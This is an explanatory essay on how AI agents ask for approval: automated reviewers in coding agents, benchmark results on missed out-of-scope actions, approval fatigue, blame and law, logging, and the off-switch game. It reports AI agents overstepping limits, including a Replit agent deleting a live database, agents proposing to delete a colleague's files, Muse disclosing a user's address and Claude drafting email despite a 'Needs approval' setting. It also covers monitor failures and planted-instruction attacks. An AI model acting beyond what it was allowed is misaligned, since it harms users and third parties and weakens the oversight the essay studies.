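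Clicks on "always allow" only add permissions, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to revoke unused ones. They call the resulting buildup scope creep. They report that overly broad access contributed to an accident in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during development work. The configuration gave the agent write access that the task didn't need.

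Anthropic reports that about half of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about a percentage point a week. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so allowing all such commands permits almost as much as allowing any shell command.

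It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if the figures cover all users, and about half did if they cover only rule writers. Either way, many people who appeared to be approving commands had exempted the most powerful ones. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

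These users weren't necessarily careless. A developer who runs tests forty times a day has good reason to stop approving each run, and "allow Python" is the obvious rule to write. But that rule allows much more than running tests. A narrower rule would allow only the project's test command.

Auto mode partly fixes this. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code and sends the commands they cover to the automated reviewer. Narrow rules still apply. The suspended rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

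OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". It describes this as one of the problems caused by frequent prompts, along with users switching off all restrictions and approving commands they don't understand.

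### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more heavily on a sandbox. Codex can read files, edit a designated folder and run commands there without asking, but has no network access. Actions outside these limits need approval. In *Auto-review* mode, a separate model gives or refuses that approval.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, in proportions based on OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. After four refusals Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The proportions depend on the task and how the sandbox is set up, so they could be quite different at another company.

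The automated reviewer approves 99% of requests, slightly more than the 97% that people approve in Claude Code. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. Judging that requires counting how many harmful actions the reviewer stops.

OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90% of invented cases of overreach. It also stopped 99% of attacks that used planted instructions to run hostile code or send data out, though the figure fell to 90% when the test included destructive deletions and tampering. OpenAI considers most of those extra misses too minor to matter. Anthropic's figures imply a lower rate for overreach, 83%, but they come from real incidents, which may be harder to recognise than invented ones.

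According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, an agent whose action is refused must find a substantially safer route or ask the user. Codex halts the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. If a review times out, Codex reports this separately from a refusal and tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe, a distinction missing from Cursor's planning-mode timer. A user can overrule a refusal once, for one exact action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

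In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that Cursor's version, also called Auto-review, handles most actions with lists of allowed commands and a sandbox, and a small model reviews the rest. The model can open files in the project before deciding, because whether a command that runs a script is dangerous depends on what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the model allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

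The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats contain at least one interruption. Cursor has made this mode the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions the reviewer misses, so the 4% block rate doesn't show how well it works.

| | Runs without review | Reviewer blocks | Returns to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading, narrow allow rules, edits in the project | 0.4% of ordinary actions | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |
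| Codex | Anything inside the sandbox | About 1% of reviewed actions | When no safer route exists, or after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in 50 |
| Cursor | Allowed or sandboxed commands | About 4% of reviewed actions | In about 7% of chats |

The percentages in the middle column aren't directly comparable across products. The more a product allows without review, the riskier the remaining actions are, and the larger the share of them a good reviewer should block.

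Designers can also divide actions without a second model. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run large computations. By default, edits in the user's workflow and data folders go ahead without a prompt. Edits anywhere else in the user's home folder require approval, because they could change the agent's own permissions. Submitting a computation always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands. Such rules are predictable, but they can't distinguish a sensible submission from a wasteful one, so a person has to judge each submission.

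### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Automated reviewers do far worse when the user's request is vague about its limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files, in which the goal was clear but the exact targets or the acceptable risk were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions. Among the actions its reviewer evaluated, it missed 70% of the overreaching ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

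The reviewer therefore stopped about 30% of overreaching actions and 32% of permitted ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, and they say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the two figures reflect different work. That seems right. How well auto mode protects a user depends on how often their requests are similarly ambiguous, and people who type quick instructions probably make many such requests.

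In November, Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks to find out why reviewers fail. They had already found that the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, approved most out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54%, but its apparent improvement since April could easily be chance. There were only 24 such actions, and when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them, the reviewer missed 10 one time and 16 another.

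More capable reviewers didn't solve the problem. A stronger model in Codex missed 82 of 84 actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. In Claude Code, a stronger model missed only one of 24, but because it refused to give any reasoned verdict. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

The main cause was incomplete requests. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. A reviewer that receives only the request can't determine that those files are off limits, although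 a cautious one might block the action or ask.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose objects the agent could change and in which part of the system.

| | Missed before | Missed after | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

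The sentence reduced both kinds of error, which making the reviewer stricter or more lenient can't do. It helped the agents even more. When the three agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

Real users will gain less than this, because the researchers used the benchmark's answers to write the added sentences. Someone who forgets that a colleague's files are in the folder won't think to exclude them. Still, one question at the start about whose files the agent may delete could prevent more overreach than a prompt before each deletion.

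Stating the limits also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's design, which withholds tool results from the reviewer to protect it from planted instructions. An agent's request to cancel a job by number doesn't show who owns the job. In a common test procedure with the limits stated, reviewers without access to tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, while those with access missed 4%. Anthropic reports that including tool results together with the agent's messages made its reviewer worse at catching overreach. Both findings may hold, because Anthropic's test didn't supply such explicit limits. Whether to show the reviewer tool results probably depends on whether hostile text or mistaken identity is the greater danger in a given task.

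A reviewer can also identify an action as unauthorized and still approve it. Codex's reviewer rates authorization and risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorization and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want from the reviewer. Some users may be glad that it allows minor violations, though a colleague whose files are affected probably won't be.

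*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes that the software run a command first, then give the reviewer a report of its effects along with the user's task. If the reviewer approves, the software keeps the result. If not, the agent receives the reason and revises its plan. A report that a command deleted 400 files is easier to judge than the command itself, but it can't include limits that the user never stated.

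### Agents that spend money and send messages

Agents for the general public ask for approval on a larger share of their actions than coding agents do, because their actions often reach other people or spend money, and version history can't reverse a payment. They also need fewer approvals in total, and their questions are in plain language.

OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves with a method such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). These steps take more effort than tapping "yes" and make the user look at the price.

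*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that in December OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan and Wallet to Plus users in the United States, and that purchases still require approval. But OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so the approval requirement may be only a starting point.

OpenAI's browsing agent also asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and refuses forbidden tasks, according to the *ChatGPT agent* help page. On certain sites, a "watch mode" requires the user to supervise the agent, so it can't use those sites when nobody is there to review its actions.

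Anthropic's counterpart to Dots is Claude Duet, which works through a user's connected accounts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced it in October as a research preview with a waiting list. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, its actions fall into several groups:

- **Approval needed:** sending potentially sensitive messages and deleting information.
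- **Approval needed every time:** making payments and creating accounts, so a user can't turn one yes into a standing rule.
- **Forbidden even with approval:** trading securities, moving money between bank accounts and entering someone else's account.

Duet's approval requests show the action, its destination and its content, including any recipients. A separate automated check compares each action with what the user wanted. A person and an automated check therefore both review Duet's riskiest actions, while auto mode usually has only the automated check. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting how often Duet requests approval, because too many requests "teach people to tap through them".

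Anthropic's *Claude Duet* product page shows a sample request to pay a $640 permit fee, with eight minutes left to approve it. Someone who checks messages every ten minutes on average would have about a 55% chance of seeing it in that time. If they miss it, the agent presumably doesn't pay, so the payment is delayed and the agent may have to ask again.

The Work agent from Mistral, a French AI company, asks for approval for a wider range of actions. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals* page, the agent stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This rule is simple to understand and hard to get wrong. But a user who has the agent update fifty calendar entries may face fifty requests, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that the user will pay little attention to the later ones.

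Giving out information can do as much harm as spending money. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a September 2026 Guardian report that Muse, Meta's personal agent, disclosed a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. Arranging a sale may look like one action to the user who delegates it, but it can require several disclosures, and this user would evidently have wanted a say in at least one of them.

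### What users can see and change

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions, and tried five products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They assessed whether each proposal let users set permissions with little effort, gave the permissions a precise formal meaning, and used ordinary software to enforce them predictably. Twelve proposals tried to reduce effort, eleven had a formal basis and twelve had predictable enforcement, but none fully achieved all three.

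The products mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. Codex was the clearest, with an explicit reviewer setting that was off by default, but users couldn't turn the reviewer on for only some tools. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode didn't let users set permissions for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without asking.

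Claude's chat app had a "Needs approval" setting, but Claude sometimes created an email draft under it without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user who selects "Needs approval" expects to be asked, although the inference may have been reasonable and a draft does little harm. The only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw an agent's access to a folder within a session once they had granted it.

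Some of these details are out of date. OpenAI's current help page lists ways to approve future actions in advance, which Michael and Roesner couldn't find in ChatGPT, and Anthropic has since made automated review an explicit default. Michael and Roesner's complaint about control probably applies to more people now than in June, because far more people have an automated reviewer they didn't choose.

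Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial products did. Two other proposals learned from a user's decisions but gave the user no way to undo what they had learned, so the agent could keep acting on one hasty approval indefinitely.

The three qualities also conflict more than Michael and Roesner suggest. Software can enforce "delete only my own files" perfectly, but someone has to write that rule before the agent starts. Most of the failures that Yang and colleagues found happened where nobody had written a rule. A system that predicts the missing rules saves the user effort, but those rules are still guesses, however strictly the system enforces them. An agent could instead draft the limits for a task and ask the user to correct them, so that the user reads one draft carefully instead of answering dozens of prompts.

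## Who is responsible for an approval, and who for a silence

Some harmful actions will still run however an organisation divides its agent's actions between rules, models and people, and somebody will ask whose fault it was. Suppose the subscription agent has cancelled the older storage account and the family photographs are gone. The user approved the cancellation if the agent had to ask first, but only failed to veto it if the agent could proceed unless stopped.

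Calling someone responsible can mean that they caused the harm, that other people blame them for it, or that the law makes them pay for it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but doesn't deserve blame, and an employer who did nothing to cause an employee's mistake may still have to pay for it.

### Causing harm by doing nothing

One way to test whether a person caused a loss is to consider what would have happened if they hadn't been there. Under ask-first, the agent would still be waiting for an answer and the photographs would be safe, so the user's approval caused the loss. Under proceed-unless-vetoed, the agent would have cancelled the account anyway, so the user's silence seems to have caused nothing. Another way is to compare what the person did with what they could have done. By that test, both users caused the loss, because refusing or objecting would have prevented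 it.

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) takes a third approach and measures an operator's causal responsibility by their unique contribution to the result. In one control-room scenario, the automated alerts were so much more reliable than the operator that a rational operator would always have followed them, making the operator's causal responsibility zero. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who can't tell harmful requests from good ones has little causal responsibility under either default, whatever they decide. That seems too lenient on a reviewer who could have asked what a command does before approving it.

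### Acts, omissions and blame

People often have good reasons to blame an omission less than an act. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) lists several. Someone who fails to act may not know about the danger. Acting usually takes more effort, which suggests a stronger intention and often a worse motive. The law usually treats omissions more leniently too, for such reasons.

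Spranca and colleagues then tested whether people still make the distinction when those reasons don't apply. They gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it himself. Although John wants the same result in both, 65% of the students rated his silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one student rated it as more immoral. In a second story, 68% thought it less bad for a witness to withhold the truth from the police than to lie to them. Most of the students who judged John's silence more leniently also said he played a smaller part in causing the illness.

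*Omission bias*, a preregistered experiment with 313 people, replicated the result. But the effect was weaker in a follow-up by Spranca and colleagues, in which John was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it. Only about a third of the participants who saw John's intentions as equal in at least one story still judged the omission more leniently.

Spranca and colleagues call this a bias because they see no moral difference between an act and an omission when intentions, knowledge and consequences are the same. Some philosophers disagree, mostly because of cases where killing seems clearly worse than letting die. The dispute matters for a reviewer who reads a notice, recognises the danger and keeps quiet. Most reviewers who let harm through don't recognise the danger. The user who never opened the notice didn't know about the photographs, and neither did the user who approved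 without reading.

However, the user who tapped "approve" is slightly more to blame than the one whose notice went to a spam folder, because they knew they were authorising something they hadn't read, while the other user may not have known there was anything to read. This difference disappears if someone deliberately ignores every notice.

The preference for omissions may also affect reviewers. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, used scenarios in which a change happens unless someone acts to stop it, as under proceed-unless-vetoed. People still preferred inaction, and reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from acting. A reviewer who is unsure whether to veto a server restart may let it go ahead because they would feel worse about wrongly stopping it than about wrongly staying silent. Under ask-first, the same reluctance would leave the request unanswered, and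 the server would not be restarted.

### The duty of someone appointed to watch

Staying silent does little to excuse someone whose job is to speak up. We blame a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer more than a passer-by who does the same, and some of the students in the 1991 study similarly condemned the silent witness because she had a duty to report the truth. A person who agrees to review an agent's notices takes on a similar duty, and can deserve blame for not reading them.

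The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows how much responsibility such a duty can place on a person. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver at the wheel, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

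The driver did have a duty to watch the road. But a duty is only fair if the person can carry it out, and people are bad at watching a reliable machine for a rare failure. A duty to review an agent's notices would be fair only if the reviewer had agreed to it and had a real chance to judge each action and stop it. A user who sets up a personal agent has at least chosen to be its reviewer, whereas an employee whom an administrator copies into forty notices a day has not.

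### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the person nearest to an automated system who is blamed when it fails, although they had limited control over it. By absorbing the blame, they protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct reading of the water level, which the operators needed, and the accident began with a clogged filter, a problem managers had long ignored. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Reporters focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that these sensors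 could ice up and had begun to replace them.

Both crews made serious mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, so they weren't merely scapegoats. Blame also doesn't always fall on the operator. When a radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators had no way of knowing it had malfunctioned, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

Under ask-first, a user who approves an action by reflex still leaves a record of consent. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal to have drivers approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. After a crash, using the signal would look like a decision, even if the driver had barely checked. An agent's approval log has the same weakness, since testers in Anthropic's experiment often approved dangerous commands.

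Under proceed-unless-vetoed, an unread notice still records that the reviewer had a chance to object. That is weaker evidence against the reviewer but can lead to the same conclusion. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault. A vendor could likewise argue that its agent sent the notice and waited the full thirty seconds, so any failure must be the reviewer's fault.

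### What experiments show about blame

Studies that directly compare blame for approving an automated decision with blame for failing to veto one are hard to find. Research on omissions suggests that people would blame the approver more, but an explicit duty to watch could reduce or remove the difference.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people assigned blame for crashes where a self-driving car with a main driver and a standby driver killed a pedestrian. In one version, the machine driving the car failed to swerve and the human on standby failed to override it, which is close to a missed veto. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points in one study and 13 in another. They also blamed the driving machine less for the same mistake when a human was on standby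 (an average rating of 57) than when another machine was (68).

The difference disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. When the machine alone had made the mistake, people blamed it about as much as they would have blamed a human. So people seem to excuse machines only when a person could also have prevented the harm.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly found that participants held the supervisor more responsible when an AI system or robot was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and held everyone else associated with it less responsible. Appointing a reviewer for an agent could therefore shift blame away from the company that built it, even if the reviewer had little chance of stopping the agent.

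Reviewers may not feel that responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants a support system left only four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject every action. In the last situation, all the actions led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but they didn't hold the drone's developer more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

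Participants who could only accept or reject a single action were in effect answering an approval prompt. They rarely rejected the action (22 times in about 700 decisions), presumably because rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone. A user is in a similar position if refusing an agent's proposal leaves them no other way to solve the problem. A second workable option might make the user feel more responsible for the choice.

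But more responsibility doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. The participants with one option were the most accurate, because the support system had removed only wrong actions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could offer pseudo-choices, which would let people feel responsible for results they couldn't change.

### Contracts and silence

Contract law resembles ask-first in that silence usually doesn't count as acceptance. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more about it, he would consider the horse his. The nephew wanted to sell but didn't reply, and an auctioneer then sold the horse to someone else by mistake. The court held that the uncle had never owned the horse, because he couldn't bind his nephew by announcing that silence would mean yes, even though the nephew apparently did intend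 to accept.

American law generally follows the same rule, but the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, lists exceptions. Silence can count as acceptance if someone takes the benefit of services they could have refused, knowing that the provider expects payment. It can also count if the person making the offer has said that silence is enough and the recipient stays silent intending to accept, or if the two parties' past dealings make it reasonable to expect the recipient to object. People can also agree beforehand that silence will count, as they do with a subscription that renews until they cancel.

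A user who chooses proceed-unless-vetoed makes this last kind of agreement about their own agent. It is less clear that a user has agreed if the vendor chose the setting and the user never changed it.

The comparison is limited, because an agent isn't offering its user a contract. When an agent places an order with a shop, US law generally favours the shop on whether the user has to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars rejecting a contract just because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

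If an agent orders forty office chairs instead of four, the user may well have to honour the order under either default. The user could argue that the mistake was obvious or that the order wasn't legally theirs, but not simply that they never read the notice. Under certain conditions, the uniform act lets a person undo their own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that agent gave them no chance to correct it. That rule may not help when the user's own agent made the error.

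The record of an approval or a notice probably matters more in a dispute between the user and the agent's vendor, or between an employee and an employer, where it can help show who took reasonable care.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight directly, but only for *high-risk* systems. These include safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive purposes such as education, asylum and criminal justice. An agent that tidies files or cancels subscriptions would therefore normally fall outside the rules. The rules apply to systems for sensitive purposes from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

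The European Commission's *Article 14* mostly leaves open which default to use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Either default could meet these requirements, though a thirty-second veto window that nobody is watching might not count as effective oversight.

The article does require ask-first for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation is important because in Skitka's experiment, a second person who shared the monitoring didn't reduce omission errors.

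Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to supply their systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on them too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and partly depends on how that organisation works. Violations would also be hard to prove, because showing that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision was.

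Awareness may not achieve much anyway, since teaching people about automation bias only partly reduced it in Skitka's experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls defining when oversight is effective an unsolved problem. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the high-risk rules, and it covers quality management. Until there is a standard for oversight, a company might try to comply by providing a training slide on automation bias and a stop button.

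### Oversight as cover

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what those policies expect of them. The requirement still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms they should have fixed or abandoned. When something goes wrong, front-line staff get the blame rather than those who chose the system.

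In Detroit, for example, police arrested the wrong man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also criticises guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Green's reason is that people often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. Such guidance would suit agents particularly badly, because when few proposals are harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves nearly all of them.

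Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to publish evidence that its planned oversight works and get public approval. A company could apply the first requirement to its agents. Before counting its reviewers' approval as a safeguard, it would measure how many harmful requests they stop.

There are still good reasons to keep human sign-off, and Green doesn't want governments to rely on algorithms alone. Some decisions belong to a person even if they decide badly. Someone may want to approve a message that goes out in their name even if a model could predict their answer perfectly. Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way. A person can explain a decision to the people it harmed and can lose their job over it.

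These reasons support having a person make the important decisions, but not requiring a person to approve every command. The administrator who gave an agent permission to delete customer records had more control over the result than the employee who approved the fortieth deletion. Requiring the administrator to sign off on that permission would hold the right person accountable.

### What to log

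A log should first distinguish the agent from its user. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) notes that agents' actions often can't be told apart from their users' actions. The log may then show that an employee deleted a folder when the agent did. South recommends that agents identify themselves separately and prove what the user has allowed them to do.

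The rest depends on the default.

| | Ask-first | Proceed-unless-vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The person, standing rule or automated reviewer that approved the action | The person who received the notice, and whether they had agreed to review it |
| Whether they could judge it | The exact request, and how long it was on screen before the answer | The exact notice, when it arrived, and whether anyone opened it in time |
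| Workload | How many requests the person answered that day | How many notices the person received that day |
| Result | "Approved", "refused" or "expired" | "No objection received", or the time of the objection and the time the agent stopped |

Under both defaults, the log should also record what the agent did, who chose the default, and who set the length of any veto window. Suppose the log shows that an employee approved a harmful deletion one second after the request appeared. That suggests carelessness. But if the employee had 140 requests that day and a manager had required approval for all of them, much of the responsibility belongs to the manager.

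Such logs can't prove that someone who opened a notice read it, and an employer could use the timings to monitor staff. A company that controls the log can also show only the entries that favour it, so reviewers should be able to see their own records.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to produce logs automatically, and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each result. Their names will show whom to blame for a false match, but not whether those people had enough time or information to notice it.

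## How an agent should choose between asking and proceeding

An agent has to decide whether to ask a person before taking its next action, usually without knowing exactly what that person wants. Researchers worked out much of the theory for this choice long before language models could take actions such as sending email.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research system that scheduled meetings from a user's email. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want an appointment. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

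Let g be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has the goal. In Horvitz's notation, A is acting, G is having the goal and ¬ means "not". Each combination has a utility u, which measures how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utilities are then

acting: g × u(A,G) + (1 − g) × u(A,¬G)

not acting: g × u(¬A,G) + (1 − g) × u(¬A,¬G)

The two are equal when g reaches the threshold

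p* = H / (H + B)

where H = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the harm of an unwanted action and B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the benefit of a wanted one. Above p*, acting is better. This is the error model's comparison of (1 − p)B with pH in another form, where p is the probability that the action is harmful.

The threshold for acting depends on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold is higher. It is lower when the user is in a hurry, because doing nothing then does more harm.

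Asking usually turns out better than an unwanted action and slightly worse than a wanted one, which gives two thresholds instead of one. Suppose the user always answers correctly and each question costs them c in time and attention. Then the agent should

- act if p is below c/H;
- ask if p is between c/H and 1 − c/B;
- do nothing if p is above 1 − c/B.

In the photo-storage example, cancelling saves $120 but has a 1% chance of losing the photographs, so it is better than doing nothing for any loss below $11,880. If the agent can ask a question that takes $1 worth of the user's attention, asking is better than cancelling for any loss above $100.

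If the user didn't respond, LookOut treated the silence as a no, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on how likely the user was to want help. Users could set the two thresholds themselves. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended this kind of partial help whenever a system is unsure.

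### What an answer is worth

The thresholds show when to ask, but not what to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard idea from decision theory to language-model agents. A question is valuable to the extent that its answer should lead to a better action:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y|q) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here V(b) is the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs b, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing answer y. The sum covers every possible answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the drawbacks of asking, and otherwise acts on its current beliefs.

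If the photographs are worth $5,000, cancelling the account immediately has an expected value of $118.80 minus $50, or $68.80. If the agent first asks what the account holds and gets a reliable answer, it will cancel only if the account is empty, which raises the expected value to $118.80. Asking is therefore worth $50. Asking why the user opened two accounts is worth nothing if the agent would cancel the same one whatever the answer.

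This method takes the stakes into account, unlike a fixed confidence level. An agent that asks questions until it is 90% sure will treat a guessing game and a medical diagnosis alike. Dong and colleagues tested their method on both of these tasks, as well as on choosing flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

But the agent supplies the probabilities, and they may be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a method for a weaker model to decide when to pass a task to a stronger one. Simulations in the paper confirm that the method fails when the weaker model's confidence doesn't match its real chance of success. An agent that is wrongly certain the account is empty will calculate that asking is worthless.

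### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants what is best for the human but doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off.

| | Human allows the action | Human stops the robot |
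|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | U | U |
| Robot announces and waits | U | 0 |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the human knows U and chooses rationally, the robot never loses by waiting. The human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}

With only two possible outcomes, the gain is the smaller of (1 − p)B and pH. For the $5,000 photographs, it is $50. This equals the value of the question because the human's decision gives the robot information about U. The gain is zero only if the robot is already sure whether the action is good.

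The human in this game always makes a choice, so the game doesn't help decide how an agent should interpret silence. It is about the prior question of whether a person gets a say at all.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The human's judgement gets noisier as β grows. At zero the human is always right, and at high values the decision is close to a coin flip. If the robot believes an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50, acting at once is worth 4 on average.

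| Noise (β) | Human allows the good action | Human allows the harmful one | Robot's gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 62% | 8% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 55% | 27% | −0.4 |

In this example the gain shrinks mainly because the human stops more good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

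Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

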